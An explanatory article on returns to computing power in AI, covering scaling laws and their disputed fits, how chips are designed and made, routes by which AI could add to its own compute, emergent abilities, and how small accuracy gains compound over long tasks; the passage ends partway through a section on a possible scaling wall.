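# Returns to computing power in AI, and AI's role in designing hardware and acquiring compute

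## What are returns to compute, and how could AI add to its own computing power?

Returns to compute are the improvements in an AI system's performance that come from using more computation. *Trends in AI* (2026), from the nonprofit research institute Epoch AI, estimates that the compute used for leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. This computation runs on specialised chips, and AI systems now help engineers design those chips, tune the software that runs on them and earn the money that pays for more of them. AI's progress therefore depends partly on how much it can add to its own computing power.

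### Compute and the chips that supply it

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by more than 100 experts, "compute" can mean chips together with their software and infrastructure, the hardware alone, or a measure of the calculations a processor can perform. In studies of returns, it usually means an amount of calculation, which researchers count in FLOP. Our World in Data's *Computation used to train notable artificial intelligence systems, by domain* (2026) defines one FLOP as a single addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of floating-point numbers, the format computers use for decimals. A chip's speed is a different quantity, measured in FLOP per second.

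Training compute is the calculation a developer does once to produce a model. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* counts only the floating-point operations (FLOP) used to train the final version, leaving out experiments and abandoned attempts. Developers seldom publish the number, so analysts estimate it from either the model's design and the amount of training data or the hardware and how long it ran. The largest training run in Epoch AI's summary of its findings is xAI's Grok 4, at about 5×10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. A chip performing 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second without pause would need about 16,000 years to do that many, and 100,000 such chips would need about 58 days. This fits the *International AI Safety Report*'s description of the main stage of training as taking weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips.

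Inference compute is the computation used each time someone runs the finished model. For most of the past decade, capability gains came largely from bigger training runs. More recently, developers have also made substantial gains with "reasoning" systems, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. These systems use more compute per question, and more in training to learn to do this. "More compute" can mean more training compute or more inference compute, and the returns to each may differ.

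An accelerator is a chip built for the arithmetic of AI. The best-known are Nvidia's GPUs, such as the H100; others include Google's TPU and Amazon's Trainium. Neural networks, the layers of adjustable numbers behind modern AI, require a huge number of nearly identical calculations that do not depend on one another's results. An ordinary central processor does these calculations in sequence. CSET's *AI Chips*, from a Georgetown University research centre on technology and security, explains that accelerators do many of them at once and store each number at low precision, which takes fewer transistors per calculation. As a rough rule, halving the precision doubles the number of calculations a chip can do per second. But common number formats have already shrunk from 32 bits to 8 or 4, and Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) finds little or no room to shrink them further.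 Because accelerators differ greatly in speed, analysts often measure capacity in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would supply the same computing power.

### Three questions about returns

People arguing about whether AI "scales well" often conflate three questions: whether more compute improves performance at all, whether each additional unit of compute improves it less than the last, and whether more compute lets AI solve new kinds of problems. The answer to all three can be yes.

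There is little dispute that more compute improves AI. Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, an overview of its research, reports that training with more compute, power and data has consistently led to better performance. Compute explains only part of these gains, because methods also improved over the same years. Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025), an essay from a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, cites estimates that training compute grew fourfold a year, while better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given result to a third each year. Those better algorithms raised algorithmic efficiency, which is how much capability a training method and its data yield per unit of compute. Multiplying the fourfold growth in compute by the threefold gain in efficiency gives growth in "effective compute" of about twelvefold a year.

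Whether returns to compute are diminishing depends on how fast capability grows relative to compute. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmark results into one score. Epoch AI finds that the best score has risen in a roughly straight line, by 14 points a year, since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. Training compute has multiplied over the same period. Returns therefore look diminishing on this index, because equal gains have come with larger and larger increases in compute. But a point on the index has no fixed value, and on a different scale the same progress could appear to speed up or slow down.

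It is harder to tell from an average whether a model can solve new kinds of problem. A model might improve steadily at tasks it could already attempt and gain nothing elsewhere, or a small gain in accuracy might be just enough for it to get a long calculation right. OpenAI's successive models GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-4 each used about 70 times the compute of the one before, and Forethought describes GPT-3 as showing signs of grasping concepts that were beyond GPT-2. This observation about particular models, made after the fact, gives no rule for predicting which new problems the next seventyfold increase will allow models to solve.

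### What a power law is, and what a straight line can hide

Researchers usually measure returns by fitting a scaling law, a formula that relates performance to compute, model size or data. The formula is very often a power law, in which multiplying the input by a fixed factor always multiplies the output by another fixed factor. For example, every tenfold increase in compute might multiply a model's error by 0.8 (an invented figure).

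| Compute (units) | Error | Extra compute for this step | Error removed | Extra compute per point of error removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0 | – | – | – |
| 10 | 8.0 | 9 | 2.0 | 4.5 |
| 100 | 6.4 | 90 | 1.6 | 56 |
| 1,000 | 5.1 | 900 | 1.3 | 703 |
| 10,000 | 4.1 | 9,000 | 1.0 | 8,789 |

The formula for this is error = 10 × *C*<sup>−0.097</sup>, where *C* is compute. Taking logarithms gives log(error) = 1 − 0.097 × log(*C*), the equation of a straight line. On a chart with two logarithmic axes, where each equal step along an axis multiplies the value by ten, the five points therefore fall on a straight line and progress looks steady. But the last step took a thousand times as much extra compute as the first and removed about half as much error.

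Economists call the slope of such a line an elasticity. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the percentage change in an output that follows from a one-percent change in an input. For a power law, the elasticity is constant and equal to the exponent. In the example, one percent more compute always removes about a tenth of a percent of the remaining error. Whether returns are good or bad depends on the exponent, not on whether the line is straight, since an output that grew as the square of its input would also make a straight line. A chart scaled so that the line runs from corner to corner hides the exponent.

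The real exponents are small. Forethought points out that in OpenAI's 2020 paper on scaling laws, bringing a language model's loss (its error in predicting text) down from 6 to 3 took a million times the compute, or twenty doublings. The exponent was 0.05, so each doubling cut the loss by a little over 3 percent. OpenAI's chart for its reasoning model o1 plots accuracy on a mathematics contest on an ordinary scale against compute on a logarithmic scale. A straight line on that chart means that each equal gain in accuracy multiplies the compute needed by the same factor, so the compute needed grows exponentially with accuracy.

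Spending more on compute may still be worthwhile, because loss is only a technical measure. Forethought allows that financial returns may rise much faster than loss improves, perhaps fast enough for each generation of models to pay for the next. The cost of a FLOP also changes. *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings* (2026) argues that diminishing returns place a growing burden on developers, who can sustain it only while hardware, algorithms and systems keep becoming more efficient. According to Epoch AI, the performance per dollar of AI chips has grown by about 49 percent a year since 2023. At that pace, a developer with a fixed budget would wait nearly six years for each tenfold increase in compute shown in the table. Most developers have instead spent more, and all of them have a reason to want better chips sooner.

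### How a chip comes into being

Engineers first choose a chip's architecture, including how many arithmetic units it will have, how much memory, and how data will move between them. They then write code that describes the chip's logic, usually at register-transfer level (RTL), which specifies what the circuit does at each tick of its clock. Software converts this code into a netlist, a list of logic gates and the connections between them.

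Physical layout turns the netlist into a geometric design. Engineers use software to arrange the large blocks (floorplanning), position the gates (placement), distribute the clock signal and run the wires (routing). They then run final checks, called sign-off, before tape-out. *Ic Design*, a guide from the engineering association IEEE, describes tape-out as the delivery of the completed geometric database to the factory. The programs that support all these steps are called electronic design automation (EDA) tools.

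Verification means checking that the circuit does what its designers intended. *A Survey on LLM-Integrated Hardware Design Verification* (2026) describes it as an activity that runs through the whole design flow, and a fault found late can send engineers back to an earlier stage. *Design Conductor* (2026), a paper on an AI agent that designs processors, reports that estimates often put verification above half of total spending. If those estimates are right, a tool that made every other design step free would save less than half of the total. Engineers take such care because they cannot patch a finished chip the way programmers patch software. For TSMC's N2 process, one of the most advanced, *Design Conductor 2.0* (2026) cites an estimate of more than $30 million for the masks alone, which are the patterned plates used to print a chip's layers.

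Design ends at tape-out and produces a file. Fabrication, the first manufacturing stage, then builds the chip in layers on a disc of silicon. Modern chips can have as many as 100 layers, according to *How microchips are made*, an introduction from ASML, the Dutch maker of chip-printing machines. The factory deposits material, prints a pattern with light, etches it and alters the silicon's electrical properties. It repeats this cycle hundreds of times, first for the transistors and then for the metal that connects them, as imec's *How are microchips made?* explains. ASML says production can take up to four months, while *Mapping the Semiconductor Supply Chain*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, gives four to six months and more than 500 stages.

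Packaging joins the processor to its high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that is an AI chip's most expensive component, and encloses both. Three companies make most of that memory, and TSMC, the Taiwanese company that fabricates nearly all leading AI chips, joins it to the processor. Nvidia, Google and Amazon design accelerators but send the files to TSMC, so design and manufacturing usually happen at different firms. The last stage, installation, is closer to construction. Workers mount the chips in data centres, the largest of which go from empty land to operation in under two years, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*.

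### The routes from AI to more compute

AI could add to its own computing power through better chips, better use of existing chips, and more chips.

Better chips perform more operations per second, per dollar or per watt without requiring more factories. AI can help design a particular chip, at any stage before tape-out, or contribute to research on the manufacturing process, such as ASML's work on printing machines. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) notes that factories can often start printing a new design at once, whereas a new printing machine must first be built and installed. Even with a new design, producing a large stock of working chips takes many months.

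Existing chips can be used better without building a factory. An accelerator rarely works at its rated speed, because its arithmetic units spend part of their time waiting for data. Programmers recover some of that time by rewriting kernels, the small programs that each carry out one operation on the chip (such as a matrix multiplication), or by scheduling jobs so that fewer machines stand idle. These gains can arrive within days, but they are limited. Cunningham and colleagues observe that if kernels already reach 50 percent of what the hardware allows, they can improve only by a factor of two. A better training method gets more capability out of each FLOP without changing the number of FLOP, so it raises effective compute but not compute itself. Forethought counts all such advances as software.

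AI could add to its computing power by earning money to buy chips or by helping to build them. A capable model earns revenue that its owner can spend on hardware, and Cunningham and colleagues consider it self-evident that this is already happening within individual firms. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Investors supplied part of that money, so the increase does not measure what the models earned. While factories are full, one developer's order displaces another's, and the world's supply grows only when chipmakers, memory makers and their suppliers expand together. AI could eventually help with that expansion through robots that build and run chip factories. Forethought expects this to be the last part to be automated and to take the longest to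 have an effect, since a new factory takes years.

Each route creates the same feedback loop, in which a better AI system helps people obtain more compute, and that compute goes into a still better system. Cunningham and colleagues remark that most technologies arguably feed back into their own production in some such way. Whether this loop speeds up, holds steady or fades depends on the strength of every link, which economists' models try to estimate. Under the power law, the amount of compute added in each round matters. Starting from the single unit of compute in the table, if each round added nine units, the error would fall from 10 to 8.0, then to 7.5, 7.2 and 7.0. For the error to keep falling by a fifth each round, compute would have to grow tenfold each time.

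## How much does a model improve when its training compute grows?

Researchers usually measure a language model's improvement by its prediction loss, which is how badly it predicts the next piece of text. OpenAI in 2020 and Google's DeepMind in 2022 each fitted a law relating this loss to compute. Under the DeepMind law, ten times as much compute removes about 30 percent of the loss that more compute and data could eliminate.

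### Prediction loss

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Its loss on each token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it assigned to the token that actually came next. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, uses the example "I really like chocolate", where the model sees the first three words and has to predict "chocolate". If it gave "chocolate" a probability of 0.5, the loss is 0.69, and if it gave a probability of 0.01, the loss is 4.6. The average over a long text is the cross-entropy loss, also known as log-perplexity. Perplexity is *e* raised to the power of this average. A loss of 2 gives a perplexity of 7.4, which means the model is about as uncertain as someone choosing among seven equally likely tokens.

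Developers first train a model to lower its loss on an enormous body of text, a stage called pretraining. They then teach it to behave as an assistant, largely through reinforcement learning. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) describes pretraining as building a compressor, because a model that predicts a text well can store it in fewer bits. The loss cannot fall to zero, since even a perfect predictor would not always know the next word. The part of the loss above this minimum is called the reducible loss.

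### Two laws, and why they disagreed

In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) trained transformers, the type of neural network behind today's language models. The models ranged from 768 parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) to 1.5 billion, and were trained on 22 million to 23 billion tokens of text from web pages that Reddit users had linked to. Loss fell as a power law in each of three quantities, as long as the other two were not limiting it: model size (with an exponent of 0.076), data (0.095) and compute (0.050). The network's shape had little effect on loss, even when the ratio of width to depth changed by a factor of 40.

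Training takes about six FLOP per parameter per token, so compute is roughly *C* = 6*ND*, where *N* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of tokens. With a fixed amount of compute, a developer can train a bigger model only by using less text. Kaplan and colleagues concluded that most of any increase in compute should go to a bigger model, with *N* growing as *C*<sup>0.73</sup> and *D* as *C*<sup>0.27</sup>. With ten times the compute, a developer would train a model about 5.4 times larger on about 1.9 times as much text. According to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), this conclusion led to very large models such as GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens.

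Two years later, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, concluded that developers had been making their models too big for the compute they used. They trained more than 400 models, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens, and estimated the best balance between model size and data in three ways. First, they used the losses recorded during training to find the best model size at each level of compute. Second, they fixed nine compute budgets and varied the model size within each to find the lowest loss. Third, they fitted a formula to all the final losses. The best model size grew as compute to the power 0.50, 0.49 and 0.46 respectively, so size and data should grow at about the same rate.

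DeepMind then tested this at full scale by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. This used the same compute as its earlier model Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla beat Gopher on a wide range of tests, and scored more than seven points higher on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. It also took less compute to run because it was a quarter of the size.

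Hoffmann and colleagues trace the disagreement to two features of the OpenAI experiments. One is the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters. Developers lower it gradually so that the model settles. Kaplan and colleagues used the same schedule of about 130 billion tokens for every model and took some of their losses from partway through it, when the learning rate was still high. Those losses were higher than they would have been at the end of a shorter schedule, which distorted the estimate of how much extra data helps. The other is model size. Many of the OpenAI models had fewer than 100 million parameters, and the best achievable loss does not follow a perfectly straight line from small models to large ones.

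### What ten times the compute removes

The formula that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted is

L(*N*, *D*) = E + A/*N*<sup>α</sup> + B/*D*<sup>β</sup>

E is the lowest possible loss, set by the unpredictability of text itself. The second term is the loss added by having a finite model, and the third is the loss added by having finite data. The fitted values are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. For Chinchilla, the second and third terms are 0.08 and 0.16, for a total loss of 1.94. For Gopher, they are 0.05 and 0.25, for a total of 1.99. Compared with Chinchilla, Gopher's larger size lowered its loss by 0.03, but its smaller amount of training text raised it by 0.09.

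The formula also shows how loss falls with compute when a developer balances size and data:

1. For a given budget, a model 1 percent larger leaves room for about 1 percent less text. The model penalty shrinks by α percent of itself and the data penalty grows by β percent of itself.
2. At the best balance these changes cancel, so αA/*N*<sup>α</sup> = βB/*D*<sup>β</sup>. The two penalties therefore keep the same ratio as compute grows, and *N*<sup>α</sup> and *D*<sup>β</sup> rise by the same factor.
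3. Since *N* × *D* grows in proportion to *C*, *N* must grow as *C*<sup>β/(α+β)</sup> and *D* as *C*<sup>α/(α+β)</sup>.
4. Putting either result back into its penalty gives reducible loss proportional to *C*<sup>−κ</sup>, where κ = αβ/(α+β). *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings* gives the same expression.

With the fitted values, κ is 0.34 × 0.28 / 0.62, or about 0.15. Ten times the compute multiplies reducible loss by 10<sup>−0.15</sup>, or about 0.70, a cut of about 30 percent. Halving reducible loss takes about 90 times the compute.

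In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues reconstructed part of the data behind the formula and found that these published values fitted it poorly. The published confidence intervals were also far too narrow, since such precision would have required more than 600,000 training runs. Their own fit gives E = 1.82, A = 482, B = 2,085, α = 0.35 and β = 0.37. This raises κ to about 0.18, so ten times the compute removes about 34 percent of reducible loss. The new values also put the ideal model for Gopher's compute budget at about 72 billion parameters, close to the 70 billion in the model the original team built. The original formula had put it at 40 billion.

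The table compares the two fits for models with the best balance of size and data.

| Training compute (FLOP) | Reducible loss, 2022 fit | Total loss, 2022 fit | Reducible loss, 2024 fit | Total loss, 2024 fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10<sup>22</sup> | 0.45 | 2.14 | 0.32 | 2.14 |
| 10<sup>24</sup> | 0.22 | 1.91 | 0.14 | 1.96 |
| 10<sup>26</sup> | 0.11 | 1.80 | 0.06 | 1.88 |

At 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP, close to the scale of the original experiments, the fits agree on total loss. At 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP they differ by 0.08, which is more than the reducible loss remaining under the 2024 fit. Nobody has observed the loss floor directly, so small errors in estimating it matter more as models approach it. Theory is of little use in estimating the floor because, according to *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (2025), it is still unclear why cross-entropy follows a power law.

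### When text runs short

All of this assumes that developers can find as much text as they need. If model size and data grow equally, each tenfold increase in compute requires about 3.2 times as many tokens. At Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, a run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP needs about 18 trillion tokens and a run of 10<sup>28</sup> FLOP needs about 180 trillion.

If the supply of text stops growing, the data penalty stops shrinking. According to *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* (2024), Meta trained Llama 3 70B on 15 trillion tokens. In the 2022 fit, that much text leaves a data penalty of 0.08, regardless of model size. A balanced run would reach a total reducible loss of 0.08 at about 5×10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, roughly the size of the largest known training run. Beyond that point, a developer with only 15 trillion tokens could not match a balanced run's loss,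 however much compute it used to train a bigger model.

Llama 3 70B was trained on 15 trillion tokens, more than ten times as many as Chinchilla's ratio gives for a model of its size. Many developers now train smaller models on more data than the ratio gives, because smaller models are cheaper to run. Developers who expect heavy use accept a somewhat higher loss than they could have reached with the same training compute.

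Developers can also use compute to generate training data. OpenAI's training data for GPT-4.5 included text generated by smaller models, according to *OpenAI's GPT-4.5 Goes Big*. Better text may also reduce the amount needed. Besiroglu and colleagues cite a finding that the best number of tokens per parameter is lower when the data are of higher quality. Neither approach has a fitted scaling law as well tested as Chinchilla's, so it is hard to say how much they can make up for a fixed supply of human writing.

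### Are these returns poor?

The philosopher Toby Ord thinks the returns to training compute are poor. In his "scaling paradox" essay for Forethought, he argues that halving the loss under the OpenAI scaling laws takes a millionfold increase in compute, and he calls the laws proof of "poor but predictable scaling". He doesn't think better algorithms change this, since they reduce the compute needed for every point on the curve by the same factor and leave the exponent unchanged. He considers the Chinchilla results worse still, because their loss curve flattens out even on a chart with two logarithmic axes.

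The floor explains that flattening. Under the 2022 fit, no amount of compute can bring the loss down to 1.69, so a model with a loss of 2.14 can never halve it. Ord's factor of a million is the increase in compute needed to halve the total loss under a law with no floor, while the factor of 90 derived above is for halving only the part that training can remove. The DeepMind law does predict a smaller improvement in total loss. Going from 10<sup>22</sup> to 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP lowers it by about 11 percent, where an exponent of 0.05 would give 21 percent. But the floor is a property of text, so a model's inability to get below it is hardly a failure of scaling.

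Ord also says that people who understood the exponents were still enthusiastic because a big company could afford even a training run thousands of times larger than any before it, and the possible benefits included replacing much of human labour. His complaint is about progress per unit of resources, and he agrees that progress over time has been impressive.

The pseudonymous essayist Gwern proposes a different test in *Scaling 'Diminishing Returns'*. Returns have diminished all along the curve, so "diminishing returns" are interesting only if results are worse than the known power laws predict. This test can show whether scaling has broken down, but not whether the next tenfold increase is worth its price, which was Ord's question.

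### The slowdown of 2024 and 2025

In late 2024, news outlets reported that AI companies were no longer getting enough out of larger pretraining runs. OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025, and *Introducing GPT-4.5* presented it as an advance in pretraining, separate from the company's work on reasoning. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, warned that the model "won't crush benchmarks". Transformer, a publication on AI policy, reports that many people found it disappointing. Josh You of Epoch AI told Transformer he believes OpenAI considered the model worse at coding than Anthropic's smaller Claude 3.6 Sonnet.

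GPT-5 followed that summer. If compute had grown as much as it did between earlier GPT models, training GPT-5 would have taken about 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP. Epoch AI estimates that it instead used less pretraining compute than GPT-4.5.

One explanation for the pause is a shortage of chips. By You's estimate, OpenAI had around 500,000 GPUs at the start of 2025. A run of 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP would have occupied at least 200,000 of them, and probably about half the stock for three months, while the company also needed chips for experiments and for serving its users. Another explanation is that training models to reason gave comparable gains for a tiny fraction of the cost, so for a while developers had little reason to use scarce chips for pretraining. Both explanations imply that the pause was temporary.

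A third reading is that nothing went wrong with GPT-4.5. TBPN Digest's *Pre-training isn't dead* (2025) summarises an analysis that compared the model's benchmark results with the trend expected from its compute. The results were close to the trend, a little above it in some areas and a little below in others. That passes Gwern's test, although benchmark scores also depend on training after the pretraining stage, so they are only a rough guide to the value of pretraining. tmychow, in *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting*, adds that reinforcement learning works much better on models pretrained with more compute. A critic could reply that OpenAI might then have given GPT-4.5 the reasoning training that greatly improved its smaller models. If the resulting model would have been too slow or too expensive to offer, its size was a real drawback.

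OpenAI's own loss figures, published in November 2026, support the view that pretraining had kept working. The larger GPT-4.5 predicted better than the earlier GPT-4o, with a loss of 0.876 against 0.904, but the improvement made less difference than users had hoped. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, sees little change in OpenAI's pretraining in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, except for GPT-4.5.

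### Where prediction error stands in 2026

Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, released those figures to argue that AI companies should use perplexity as a shared yardstick. Jared Kaplan, who led the work on the 2020 laws and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, responded with his own company's figures. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he calls loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining. The table draws on two news accounts of these releases, overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) and 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026).

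| OpenAI model | Loss | Anthropic model | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | Claude 1 | 0.313 |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | Claude 3 Opus | 0.295 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.237 |
| Unreleased, November 2026 | 0.732 | Unreleased, November 2026 | 0.225 |

The two halves of the table use different data and different units, so a reader can compare the trends but not the levels. The levels also cannot be compared with the Chinchilla losses above. OpenAI tests its models on its own code, which is much more predictable than ordinary writing.

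Pretraining loss is now falling faster at both OpenAI and Anthropic. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) find that OpenAI's loss fell by 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and by 0.156 a year from February 2026. Anthropic's fell by 11 percent in the 23 months from Claude 1 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and by 15 percent in the shorter time from then to Fable 5.2. However, Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which by itself can shift the loss per token, and that its test set is small. Ord suspects that the shape of OpenAI's curve is an artefact of the measurement, but Mowshowitz thinks this is unlikely.

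A steeper curve over time does not show that returns to compute have improved. OpenAI's chart plots progress against dates, and Raschka would like to see it plotted against training FLOP instead. Anthropic has disclosed a little more about its training compute. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder and another author of the 2020 laws, said that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP to train, and often much less. Some of these models set new records. Kaplan attributes this to algorithmic progress, which he says has contributed more to recent capability gains than larger training runs have. In the Chinchilla formula, better methods and data have probably shrunk the penalties, so the same compute now reaches a lower loss, though the exponent may not have changed since 2022.

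According to 机器之心, compute still matters to Anthropic because the company uses it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning. The FLOP count of the final pretraining run excludes all three, so a law that relates loss to the size of that run covers a shrinking share of what developers use their chips for.

Perplexity can also understate a model's ability. Pachocki favours it as a measure because it sums up broad ability in one number, does not saturate as benchmarks do, and is available before reinforcement learning begins. He proposes that companies agree on perplexity limits and pass each one only once they can monitor their models well enough. Kaplan objects that a company could make its loss look worse at almost no commercial cost, and that a cap on pretraining would push developers towards heavier reinforcement learning. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal,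 2026) also quotes his argument that loss sets "a lower bound on model capabilities but not an upper bound". OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model, had a loss of 0.902, clearly worse than GPT-4.5's 0.876, but it scored 149 on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, while GPT-4.5 scored 137.

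## Do small gains in prediction bring new abilities?

Small gains in prediction can greatly expand what a model can do, but the loss alone does not show which tasks will improve or when. Loss is an average over every token in a text, and many tokens have little to do with any particular skill. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) describes a study by Elhady and colleagues in which two models had the same perplexity but differed greatly in the tasks they could perform.

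### Why test scores follow an S-shaped curve

A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions. When a model can't answer even the easiest ones, a lower loss barely changes its score. The score rises quickly as the model becomes able to answer most of the questions, then levels off when only the hardest or faulty ones remain. The same improvement in a model can therefore add one point or twenty, depending on how capable the model already was.

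Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, measured these curves using about 7,000 versions of models from 2022 to 2026. For each amount of pretraining compute, they estimated the score that only the top 2 percent of fully trained models exceed. This score follows an S-shaped curve when plotted against the logarithm of compute. At 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, it is 83 percent on a test of following instructions, 56 percent on MMLU-Pro (a harder version of the MMLU exam), 54 percent on difficult competition mathematics and 42 percent on graduate-level science questions.

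Zhang and colleagues tested whether the limits last by fitting them to older models and checking them against newer ones. On four of the six tests, the share of newer models that stayed within the limits was within two percentage points of the expected share. In mathematics, newer models kept exceeding the limit. For models with 13 billion parameters, the estimated limit in mathematics rose from 3 to 94 percent over the period, but on MMLU-Pro only from 15 to 52 percent. Better training has let small models catch up in mathematics, while larger models still have a clear advantage on tests of knowledge.

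### The dispute over emergent abilities

In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues listed 137 abilities they called emergent, meaning that smaller models lack them, larger models have them, and researchers could not have predicted them by extending the smaller models' results. Berti and colleagues give the example of adding three-digit numbers. A model with 6 billion parameters got 1 percent of the sums right, one with 13 billion got 8 percent, and one with 175 billion got 80 percent, while loss fell smoothly over the same range.

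Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that the jumps came from how researchers scored the answers. Suppose a model gets each digit of a four-digit answer right with probability *q*. The whole answer is then right with probability *q*<sup>4</sup>. As *q* rises from 0.5 to 0.7 to 0.9, the share of fully correct answers rises from 6 to 24 to 66 percent. When Schaeffer's team gave partial credit by counting wrong tokens, the arithmetic of the GPT-3 models improved much more smoothly. With more test questions, they also found that small models were already doing slightly better than chance.

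Berti and colleagues doubt that partial credit measures skill at arithmetic. If a model adds 4,237 and 5,487 and answers 2,724 instead of 9,724, only one token is wrong, but the answer is off by 7,000. Partial credit is useful for forecasting because it shows progress before any answer is fully right, but a person who needs the sum cares about the all-or-nothing score. In Wei's data, scores on a few tasks jumped even with partial credit.

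Later studies reviewed by Berti and colleagues suggest that both sides were partly right. Du and colleagues (2024) tracked three models, with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters, during training. On tests including MMLU and a set of school mathematics problems, the models stayed near chance until their loss fell below a certain level, then improved quickly. That level was about the same for all three sizes, and the jumps remained under smoother scoring. This is direct evidence that a small gain in prediction can produce a new ability, although the study covered a fairly narrow range of models.

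Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers on counting and addition, with 200 to 250 runs at each of several sizes. Near the critical size, the runs split into those that learned the task and those that failed. The chance of success rose smoothly with size, so a chart with only one run per size could show a sudden jump or a gentle slope, depending on luck. Sun and Wang (2025) looked at thousands of models on twelve benchmarks and found no sharp transitions. An ability that appears gradually across many training runs can therefore still appear suddenly in one, which may surprise a developer that can afford only one very large run.

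*Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) argues that the dispute misses the point. In the study of complex systems, a property is emergent when the system has reorganised itself so that a simpler description explains its behaviour. On this view, researchers would have to find such a reorganisation inside the network, because test scores could not show whether it had happened.

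### How small gains in accuracy add up over long tasks

Much useful work takes many steps, and a mistake at any of them can spoil the result. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, argue that this makes small gains in accuracy more valuable than they look. If each step succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, and a single mistake ruins the task, a model finishes *t* steps with probability *p*<sup>*t*</sup>. Setting this equal to one half gives the length of task that the model finishes half the time:

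*t* = ln(0.5) / ln(*p*)

| Accuracy per step | Gain in accuracy (percentage points) | Steps finished half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | – | 7 |
| 99% | 9 | 69 |
| 99.9% | 0.9 | 693 |
| 99.99% | 0.09 | 6,931 |

When *p* is close to 1, ln(*p*) is almost exactly minus the error rate, so the task length is about 0.69 divided by the error rate. Halving the error rate doubles the length. On a chart of accuracy, the later rows of the table would look like a plateau, even though each one multiplies the task length by ten.

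Even with compounding, the length of task a model can complete grows as a power law in compute, not exponentially, as long as errors per step also follow a power law. If those errors fell at the same rate as reducible loss under the 2022 DeepMind law, by about 30 percent for each tenfold increase in compute, the model could complete tasks only about 1.4 times longer with each increase. Errors on real tasks may fall faster or slower than loss.

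Sinha and colleagues tested how long models stay accurate on a task that needs no planning or outside knowledge. They gave each model a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. At each turn the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. They tested seven open models from the Qwen3 and Gemma3 families, with 4 to 32 billion parameters. All but the two smallest were almost perfect on the first step, and larger models stayed accurate for many more turns. The gains did not appear to shrink with size, although three or four sizes per family are too few to establish a law.

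Even the best of these models, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50 percent within 15 turns. With a constant accuracy of 99 percent, that would have taken 69 turns. To find out why, the researchers replaced the models' earlier answers with invented ones that contained a chosen share of mistakes. The more mistakes a model's history contained, the more it made at turn 100. Very large models (more than 200 billion parameters) performed well with a long, error-free history, but they too did worse when it contained mistakes. Errors are therefore not independent, and the formula is too optimistic for these models.

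Reasoning models did not have this problem. Qwen3 models that wrote out their thinking were just as accurate at turn 100 when every earlier answer was wrong. In another test, the researchers measured how many numbers a model could add in a single turn with at least 80 percent accuracy. GPT-5 could add 2,176, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. Large models that answered without intermediate steps could add no more than six.

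The formula also doesn't account for a model correcting its own mistakes. A model that caught nine in ten of its errors before they did any damage could work about ten times as long with the same accuracy per step. Real tasks offer more ways to go wrong than the experiment did, but they often also give the model a chance to check its work, such as by running a program to see whether it works.

### Is there a scaling wall?

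Shukla (2025) is much more pessimistic in *The AI Scaling Wall of Diminishing Returns*. He estimates that ten times the compute now raises MMLU-Pro scores by only 1 to 2 percentage points. On his curve, a tenfold increase adds about 12 points at 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, 3 points at 10<sup>26</sup> and less than 1 point beyond 10<sup>27</sup>.

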